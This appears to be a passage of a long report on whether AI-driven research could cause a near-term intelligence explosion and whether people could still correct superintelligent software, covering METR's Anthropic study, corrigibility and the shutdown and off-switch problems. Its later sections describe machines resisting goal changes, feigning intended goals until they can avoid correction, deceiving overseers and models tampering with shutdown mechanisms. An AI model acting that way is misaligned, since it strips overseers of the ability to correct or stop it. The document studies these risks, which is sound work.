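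METR tested six AI models on a problem where people had already found most of the easy improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each AI model started from a version that contestants had heavily optimized and could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people need about 16 hours of work to make training another one percent faster, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail. The contest represents AI research well on a small scale, but the starting version dates from March 2026, and Anthropic has since built several stronger models.

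Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The first premise is therefore partly true today. Whether it becomes fully true depends on whether AI learns to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, the skill it lacked on METR's open-ended tasks.

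### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence. He considers it extraordinary to claim that this growth will happen, and thinks the claim's best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't provide enough evidence for it. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that the chip industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule.

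The chip example shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that λ is larger than β. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. If better chips had automatically produced proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. It didn't, because chip companies had to hire and train people. Automated AI research would remove that restriction, so the chip industry's history supports Thorstad less than it first appears to.

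He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds. The model above avoids this problem by measuring software by the number of researchers it can supply. That measure has a different weakness, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would.

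Thorstad is right that the claim needs evidence, and the most relevant evidence is the ratio r = λ/β. In the long run, software quality doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. A self-sustaining explosion needs r above 1. In the two cases above, r is 1.2 and 0.8.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reviewed data on how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, but this is uncertain because r is very sensitive to what counts as research effort. As an invented example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold a year, r is log 3/log 2.5, or about 1.2, and the loop overcomes diminishing returns. If a better measure of effort also includes the computing power for experiments,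 and that measure grows fourfold a year, r is log 3/log 4, or about 0.8, and the loop does not overcome them.

Eth and Davidson's data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Automated researchers are copies of a few models, so they may duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ. But they could also share results instantly and remember every failed experiment, which would raise it.

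### Could computing power hold the loop back?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a serious test can occupy thousands of chips. Suppose a project takes four days of thinking and writing code and six days of waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast researchers would cut the total from ten days to six, a speedup of only about 1.7 times. If all AI research worked this way, adding automated researchers would soon make no difference.

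One answer is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can test ideas on small models first, stop failing runs early and predict some results without running anything. Another is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson find that such workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop despite the computing power that experiments require.

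The model's result depends heavily on the second answer. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally, and doubling both multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.8. If the number of researchers grows with A but the number of experiments stays fixed, λ is 0.4 and progress slows down. If each doubling of A also lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, λ is 0.8 and each doubling takes only 81 percent as long as the last. If each doubling of A allows 41 percent more experiments, λ is 0.6. So the disagreement about computing power is largely a factual one about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the newest one, more efficient algorithms help much less.

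Training time is another possible limit. Eth and Davidson note that training an AI system from scratch takes months, so a company might discover better algorithms long before it has a model that uses them. More efficient algorithms can shorten the training run, but only if the company uses the gain to finish sooner instead of training a better model. Companies can also improve an existing model with further training, which is quicker than starting again.

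Companies are also adding chips quickly. World Commerce Review cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Revenue helps pay for these chips. In May, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This is a feedback loop of its own, since better models earn more money, which buys more chips to make still better models, but revenue can't grow that fast for long.

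*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops that could drive an explosion even if the software loop never starts or quickly runs out. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots also build more factories to make them. These explosions would probably start more gradually but could become very fast later, with room for effective compute to grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. The slower start matters most for a person hoping to benefit. Nobody can build a chip factory in a few weeks, so an explosion that depends on new factories would add years to the wait.

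### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published the most explicit estimates of how large a software explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, start from the moment when AI fully automates AI research and simulate what follows. Their model needs values for four main quantities:

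- the initial speedup from automation,
- the returns to software research (r),
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits,
- how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

Davidson and Houlden guess that the explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. A "year of progress" here means progress at recent rates from software and computing power together. The simulated gains come from software alone, and new chips would add to them.

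The simple model helps explain why the two probabilities are so different. Suppose software and computing power have contributed equally to recent progress, so that three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress. If software used to double every six months, three years of AI progress equals 12 software doublings, and ten years equals 40. Assume again that automation makes the initial pace ten times faster.

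| AI progress | Doublings of software | Time with λ = 0.6 | Time with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 10 years | 40 | 8 months | 10 years |

Three years of progress could fit into one even if diminishing returns prevent a self-sustaining loop, because the initial speedup is enough in both columns. Fitting in ten years would require such a loop, and software would also have to become about a trillion times better, which may not be possible.

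The initial speedup is more doubtful than the exponents. Davidson and Houlden don't model partial automation, which is what companies have now. If AI takes over research gradually, it will already have made many of the easier discoveries by the time automation is complete, so the final step will produce a smaller jump. Progress would then speed up earlier but less abruptly. The estimates also don't independently confirm Eth and Davidson's paper, because both papers draw heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

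### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025 AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

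The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had happened. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which companies find easiest to train for.

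The case that AI progress is accelerating depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump might come from one unusually large model and never recur. The newer internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

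Outsiders also can't check why METR credits AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

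In its August risk report, Anthropic had instead concluded that its models had not reached its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

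An estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval is compatible with both "twice as fast" and "not quite twice as fast". It also fits the judgement of Chan and colleagues in September that AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, since a company whose progress has doubled in speed once is still far from compressing years of progress into months. Chan's co-authors include Clark, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

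### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks a doubling is more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much more research labour Anthropic must be getting from AI.

Cotra begins with the two factors in effective compute, computing power and software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is triple its earlier contribution. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the speedup in software progress at two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to grow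 by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the past year of fast progress, which brings her estimate of the present figure to about ten.

Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model gave a similar figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The agreement only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because the employee figures come from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Cotra also says her own figure could be substantially too high or too low.

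If Cotra is right, the feedback loop is already strong. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its former speed. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, progress speeds up again. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt this. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work were as valuable as a person's, OpenAI would have four times as much labour, and software progress would be twice as fast by Cotra's square-root rule. But Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation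 (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). Agents probably do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Pachocki does expect that, as early as 2027, AI will help discover improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, tries to measure how strong the feedback is. It breaks the loop into links, such as the effect of better models on algorithmic progress, and asks whether the whole loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that this link is the most uncertain one. Progress might speed up and then fizzle out because data, computing power or experiments run short. AI might also become very good at AI research without becoming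 much better at anything else, which would be disappointing for someone waiting for a cure. They find none of these possibilities overwhelmingly likely, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their estimates as a loose first draft.

Another year of data may not show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. After four doublings of software, the growth rate would be 32 percent higher with λ = 0.6 and 24 percent lower with λ = 0.4. METR's range for the current speedup, which Rodriguez gives as 1.3 to 3 times, is much wider than that difference. Companies are also adding chips and staff, which would hide a slowdown. A second doubling of the pace at several companies, without a matching increase in computing power, would be a clearer sign of acceleration.

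The size of the first speedup surprised forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This surprise is a good reason to give Cotra's extrapolation more weight, although it is only indirect evidence about whether another speedup will follow.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

The four premises leave out people's choices. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

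OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But the proposal is not an agreement, and OpenAI still intends to build an automated AI researcher. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists this among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop.

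Keeping people in the loop slows progress. If a person has to spend a week checking each new model before it can help to build the next one, no doubling can take less than a week, however large λ is. A cautious company would accept that delay, but it might then fall too far behind a competitor that doesn't.

### What this does to the odds

The earlier example of a person who is 45 in 2026 used invented numbers, including a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion once human-level machines exist. This led to a 10 percent chance of a singularity in time. Davidson and Houlden's estimates can replace the 50 percent. If three years of progress in one year is enough to count as an explosion, it becomes 60 percent, and the chance of a singularity in time rises to 12 percent. If ten years of progress in one year is required, the figures fall to 20 percent and 4 percent.

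The threefold difference comes entirely from the definition. Three years of AI progress at recent rates is roughly the difference between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That was an enormous improvement in software, but it has so far had little effect on how long people live. Curing ageing within a few years of HLMI would probably require something closer to the larger explosion. Otherwise, the machines would probably have to keep improving for a decade at a more ordinary pace.

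## Could humans still modify the machines' software afterwards?

Developers often release software with mistakes and fix them later. Some writers on the singularity think this will stop working, because people may be unable to change the software of machines more advanced than themselves. If so, an early singularity would help people alive today only if the developers got the software right beforehand.

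The earlier example of a 45-year-old gave a 0.6 chance to the condition that the outcome is good or people correct it. That figure combines two chances. Let p be the chance that the software is right from the start, and c the chance that people fix it in time if it isn't. The condition then holds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c.

If p is 0.4 and c is one third, the result is 0.6. If nobody can correct anything, the result drops to 0.4, and the person's chance of a singularity in time falls from 10 to about 7 percent. If people could fix four errors in five, that chance would be about 15 percent. The first attempt matters less as c rises. Raising p by ten points adds ten points to the result when c is 0, but only two when c is 0.8.

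Even software that its makers are happy with may need changes later. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that the ancient Greeks had built such machines and made their own values the machines' final goal. People today would consider the result a tragedy, since the Greeks accepted slavery. Our own values presumably have faults we haven't noticed yet.

### Versions of the claim

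The claim has no standard wording. In one of the most careful versions, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues write in *Corrigibility* (2015) that sufficiently capable systems "may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation". Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss a proposal to give an AI the right goals before it "self-improves beyond our capacity to control it". According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom thinks people must work out how to control an AI before turning it on, because a running AI will resist changes to its final goals.

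Popular accounts tend to conflate several ideas. IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* describes progress too fast for people to foresee or stop, and inventions they can't understand or control. A book chapter republished by the Lifeboat Foundation predicts that people "won't be able to keep up, much less control it".

These writers give at least four different reasons for the same conclusion: people couldn't understand the software, they couldn't get at it, they would be too slow, or the machine would resist. Each reason calls for a different remedy. A machine might accept every change people ask for even if nobody understands it, or resist even if they understand it perfectly.

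In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that writing the software would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", which is a reason to expect mistakes. Trial and error is a normal way to develop software, but it requires being able to try again after a mistake.

### Can people change software they don't understand?

People can already change AI models that they don't understand. A modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program. An automatic process sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the desired output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers can retrain a model this way without knowing what most of the individual weights do, and a more advanced model would not necessarily be harder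 to retrain.

Checking that a change has worked is much harder. A developer who can't read the weights has to test the model's behaviour. If a retrained model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day, and the estimate means little if real situations differ from the tests. Testing also depends on people recognising failures. They can find out whether a new drug works by running a trial, but they might not notice a subtle flaw in a superintelligence's plan for running an economy until it was too late to choose another.

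AI systems also rely on ordinary code, which trains and runs the models and which people can read if they have time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happens to that reading when AI writes most of the code. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and colleagues normally review it before merging it.)

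The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
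|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the 3.1-fold growth start from the same months, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person also grew, by roughly two thirds, so people were reviewing more changes than before but a smaller share of the total.

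He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

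The reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than ability. Once the doubling goal was in place, AI-authored changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes. This is weak evidence that people can't understand AI-written software, but better evidence that they will stop looking at much of it long before they become unable to understand it. When something goes wrong, they may have to repair code that no person at the company has read.

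### Can people get at the software?

The companies that develop the most capable models now mostly keep the weights on computers they control, so their staff can stop a model, retrain it or return to an earlier version. Soares and colleagues accepted in 2015 that the AI systems of the time were correctable in this sense. Most people have never had this kind of access, so the claim that "humans" would lose it applies to a small number of companies and perhaps governments.

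Humans could lose the ability to modify the software if copies spread to computers they don't control. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents can easily switch bodies or duplicate themselves exactly. Retraining one copy would leave the others unchanged. A company can also give up this ability on purpose by publishing a model's weights, since it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

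One reply is that software needs hardware, and people control the hardware. IEET's *Could the Singularity Happen Without Human Intervention?* argues that an AI of roughly human intelligence might improve its own software but couldn't improve its hardware without human help, unless robots could already collect raw materials and build machines on their own. This is a good reason to expect people to keep some leverage early on, but it weakens as machines take over factories and laboratories, which they would probably have to do to produce many of the benefits people hope for.

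Controlling the hardware mainly lets people switch a machine off. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That could prevent a disaster, but it wouldn't repair anything, and a machine that nobody dared to turn back on couldn't help someone waiting for a cure.

### Would people have enough time?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons why control might pass to machines suddenly. One is the self-improvement behind an intelligence explosion. The other is a "computing overhang", which could occur if cheap computing power accumulates for years before anyone develops the software for general intelligence. The first successful program could then immediately run as an enormous number of copies, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, a machine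 would do about 19 years of thinking during a one-week human review.

That comparison is alarming only if the machine keeps running during the review. If people can pause it, they can take as long as they like, though competition with other companies puts pressure on them to hurry. Speed is a serious problem when people can't pause the machine, or when they notice an error only after many later machines have inherited it, but speed alone doesn't make software unmodifiable.

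People could also ask machines to make the changes for them. Programmers already do something similar when they write code in a readable language and use a program called a compiler to translate it into instructions for the chip. A person might describe a fault in plain words to a trusted AI system, which would find the cause, change the newer system and test the result. The person would only need to understand the request and the evidence that the change had worked. This would deal with much of the problem of speed and some of the problem of comprehension.

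But the person then has to trust the machine that makes the change. If each generation of machines checks the next, and each check has a 99 percent chance of preserving the intended behaviour, the behaviour has an 82 percent chance of surviving twenty generations. At 95 percent per check, the chance falls to 36 percent. These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that no later machine repairs an earlier error, although a machine that has inherited a wrong goal may not treat it as an error.

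### Why a machine might resist

The most serious version of the claim is that an advanced machine would try to stop people from changing its goals. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers.

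A machine can have a reason to resist modification even without a survival instinct. Suppose its only goal is to win chess games, and it expects to win a million more. Its programmers want to retrain it to play only checkers, so it would win no more chess games. Judged by its current goal, that future is worse, so the machine has a reason to prevent the retraining, and also to prevent people from switching it off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro makes the same point about a book-loving agent that would act against everything it now values if somebody gave it the goal of burning books.

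Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. A chess machine would still change a subgoal, such as studying a particular opening, if it learned of a better way to win. Bostrom thinks protecting final goals is in a sense even more basic than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any single copy as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

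Soares and colleagues note that a machine can be clever enough to learn that its programmers intended a different goal and still have a reason to keep the one it has. It might act as if it had the intended goal until it became powerful enough to avoid correction. Errors would then be hardest to find while people could still fix them.

Omohundro describes three exceptions to this argument, including a machine that adds retribution to its goals to deter attackers. Bostrom also says that a machine might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Such a machine could welcome a change to its goals. This exception suggests that developers could build a machine whose goals include being open to correction.

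A machine with a reason to resist may still not find resistance worthwhile. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that a machine that might lose a conflict with humanity has less to gain from starting one. For example, a machine that values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 40 prefers conflict only if its chance of winning is above 40 percent. A machine could therefore cooperate for years and stop once it became strong enough, so its good behaviour before a singularity would be limited evidence about its behaviour afterwards. But the calculation also shows that people could make conflict less attractive by offering the machine more from cooperation.

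A more basic objection is that Omohundro and Bostrom describe agents with fixed, long-term goals, while a language model that answers a question and stops has no obvious reason to protect itself afterwards. Their argument applies better to agents that work for months towards a single objective, which companies are trying to build. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some current models tampered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. This suggests that resistance doesn't require superintelligence, although a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task may have no long-term goals.

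### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues asked whether developers could build a machine with no reason to resist correction. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds new machines. This last requirement is crucial in an intelligence explosion, because people would have built only the first of many generations of machines.

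Soares and colleagues think the obvious solution, penalising bad behaviour, would work badly. A machine that loses points for deceiving people still benefits if they believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that don't meet the definition of deception. The researchers compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Making the machine unsure what its goal requires isn't enough to make it accept changes either. In one thought experiment, a machine has to maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't yet know what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist if people tried to stop it from drugging everyone, because it doesn't doubt that their satisfaction is the right goal.

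They then studied a simpler problem, a machine with a shutdown button. A good design has to meet five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

A natural approach is to reward the machine for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the work is worth 10 to the machine and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The machine can also trick people into leaving the button alone, which lowers its total reward by 1, or provoke them into pressing it. The table shows the total reward it can expect from each choice.

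| Reward for shutting down | Leave people to decide | Trick people into not pressing | Provoke people into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 16 |

The machine deceives people if the reward is too low, and if it is too high, the machine tries to get them to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. When the two rewards are equal, it has no reason to interfere. A reward between 8 and 10 would also work here, but only because deceiving people lowers the machine's total reward. If it didn't, the reward would have to be exactly 10.

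Even when the rewards are equal, the machine has no reason to repair a broken button, because it gets the same reward whether or not anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops one of these requirements, the rule against causing a shutdown request, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

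### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the machine is trying to do what a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. When the machine is considering an action, it can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the machine thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

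0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the human always knows which case is true, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine has a reason to leave its off switch working because it treats the human's decision as information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

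People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the human errs more than 40 percent of the time, the machine does better by acting alone, because it would be wrong only 40 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

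This is a problem for anyone relying on the off switch after a singularity, because better machines will be more certain that their actions are good. In the next table, the stakes stay at +10 and −10, and only the machine's confidence that the action is good changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a reliable human | Asking stops paying if the human errs more than |
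|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

High confidence matters less when the possible harm is large. Suppose an action has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −1,000. Acting without asking then has an expected value slightly below zero, and asking is worthwhile even if the human errs almost half the time. So even a machine much more capable than people could have good reason to consult them about actions that might be catastrophic. But it would have to give enough weight to the small chance of catastrophe, which an overconfident machine might not do.

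Later papers relax some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out when the machine will defer to the human for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the machine know different things. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2024 paper found that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a medical AI might have data showing that a treatment is safe, and expect doctors who haven't seen the data to shut the AI down out of misplaced caution. After a singularity, machines would know many things that people don't.

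The larger limitation is that the game assumes the machine is already trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points this out and adds that making a machine do so is itself a difficult unsolved problem. The game therefore shows why a machine with the right basic goal would accept help with the details. It offers little protection if the basic goal is wrong, which is when people most need to change the software.

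An uncertain machine that asks about everything is also less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. Companies competing to sell useful machines may prefer ones that ask less.

### Could developers train machines to accept correction?

Several researchers have proposed solutions since 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to alter any goal so that a machine pursuing it also accepts updates. The method is meant to meet all the requirements except the one about new machines, which an extension addresses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that a machine should compare only futures of the same length, so that it never gains by running longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that this approach can make the machine perform worse and may fail when the machine has a very small chance of surviving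 a shutdown command.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, has a design that ranks the machine's objectives in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower one can make up for failure at a higher one. *The Oversight Game* reports that the design provably meets criteria for corrigibility without making the machine uncertain about human preferences. Nayebi (2026) also presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole. If a machine stays open to correction, its makers don't have to specify everything that people care about before they start.

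These proofs apply to mathematical descriptions of agents, and developers still have to train real systems that match them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction an unsolved design problem. It also describes a more hopeful idea from Paul Christiano: if training rewards a model for deferring to people and penalises it for avoiding shutdown, corrigibility may be a stable attractor, meaning that small departures from it tend to correct themselves. A mostly corrigible model would help people find and fix the ways in which it isn't corrigible.

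If Christiano is right, developers could start with a design that was close enough rather than perfect, and an early singularity would depend much less on getting the first version of the software right. But the idea is hard to test in advance. Today's models usually can't prevent retraining, so a model that accepts correction may behave the same way as one that has no choice.

A superintelligence could choose whether to let humans modify its software. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, or because it concludes that keeping human trust serves its purposes. The second reason is less secure, since the machine might stop accepting the constraints if human trust became less useful. The paper also considers constraints that no intelligence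 could get around, but says nobody has demonstrated any that would work against a superintelligence.

Developers have also made some public commitments to keep people in charge, such as OpenAI's goal of finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. These commitments could preserve the time and access people need to make corrections, but they don't solve the technical problem of making a superintelligence accept corrections. They are also useful only if companies honor them despite pressure from competitors.

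### Correctable by whom?

A machine that obeyed everyone would be dangerous in a different way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. An agent's developer, the organisation using it and the person giving it a task may want different things, so someone has to decide whose wishes come first. The paper describes this as partly a question of governance, which engineering alone can't settle.

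This also means that the power to modify a superintelligence could make a good outcome worse. Whoever has that power might remove a safeguard by mistake, or redirect the machine to serve themselves. If b is the chance that someone spoils software that was right at the start, the formula from the beginning becomes

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × c.

If p is 0.4 and c is one third, being able to correct the machine adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. That gain shrinks to 16 points if b is 0.1 and to zero if b is 0.5, which would leave people no better off than with a machine that nobody could change.

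## How soon longer and better lives could follow

A superintelligence that did what people wanted would still need time to make anyone healthier or richer. Ray Kurzweil said in a March 2025 speech, transcribed in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, that researchers had found a COVID-19 vaccine in two days. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) reports that regulators approved the first vaccines of that type in nine months. A machine that found the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved two days, less than 1 percent of the total time.

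### Four kinds of benefit

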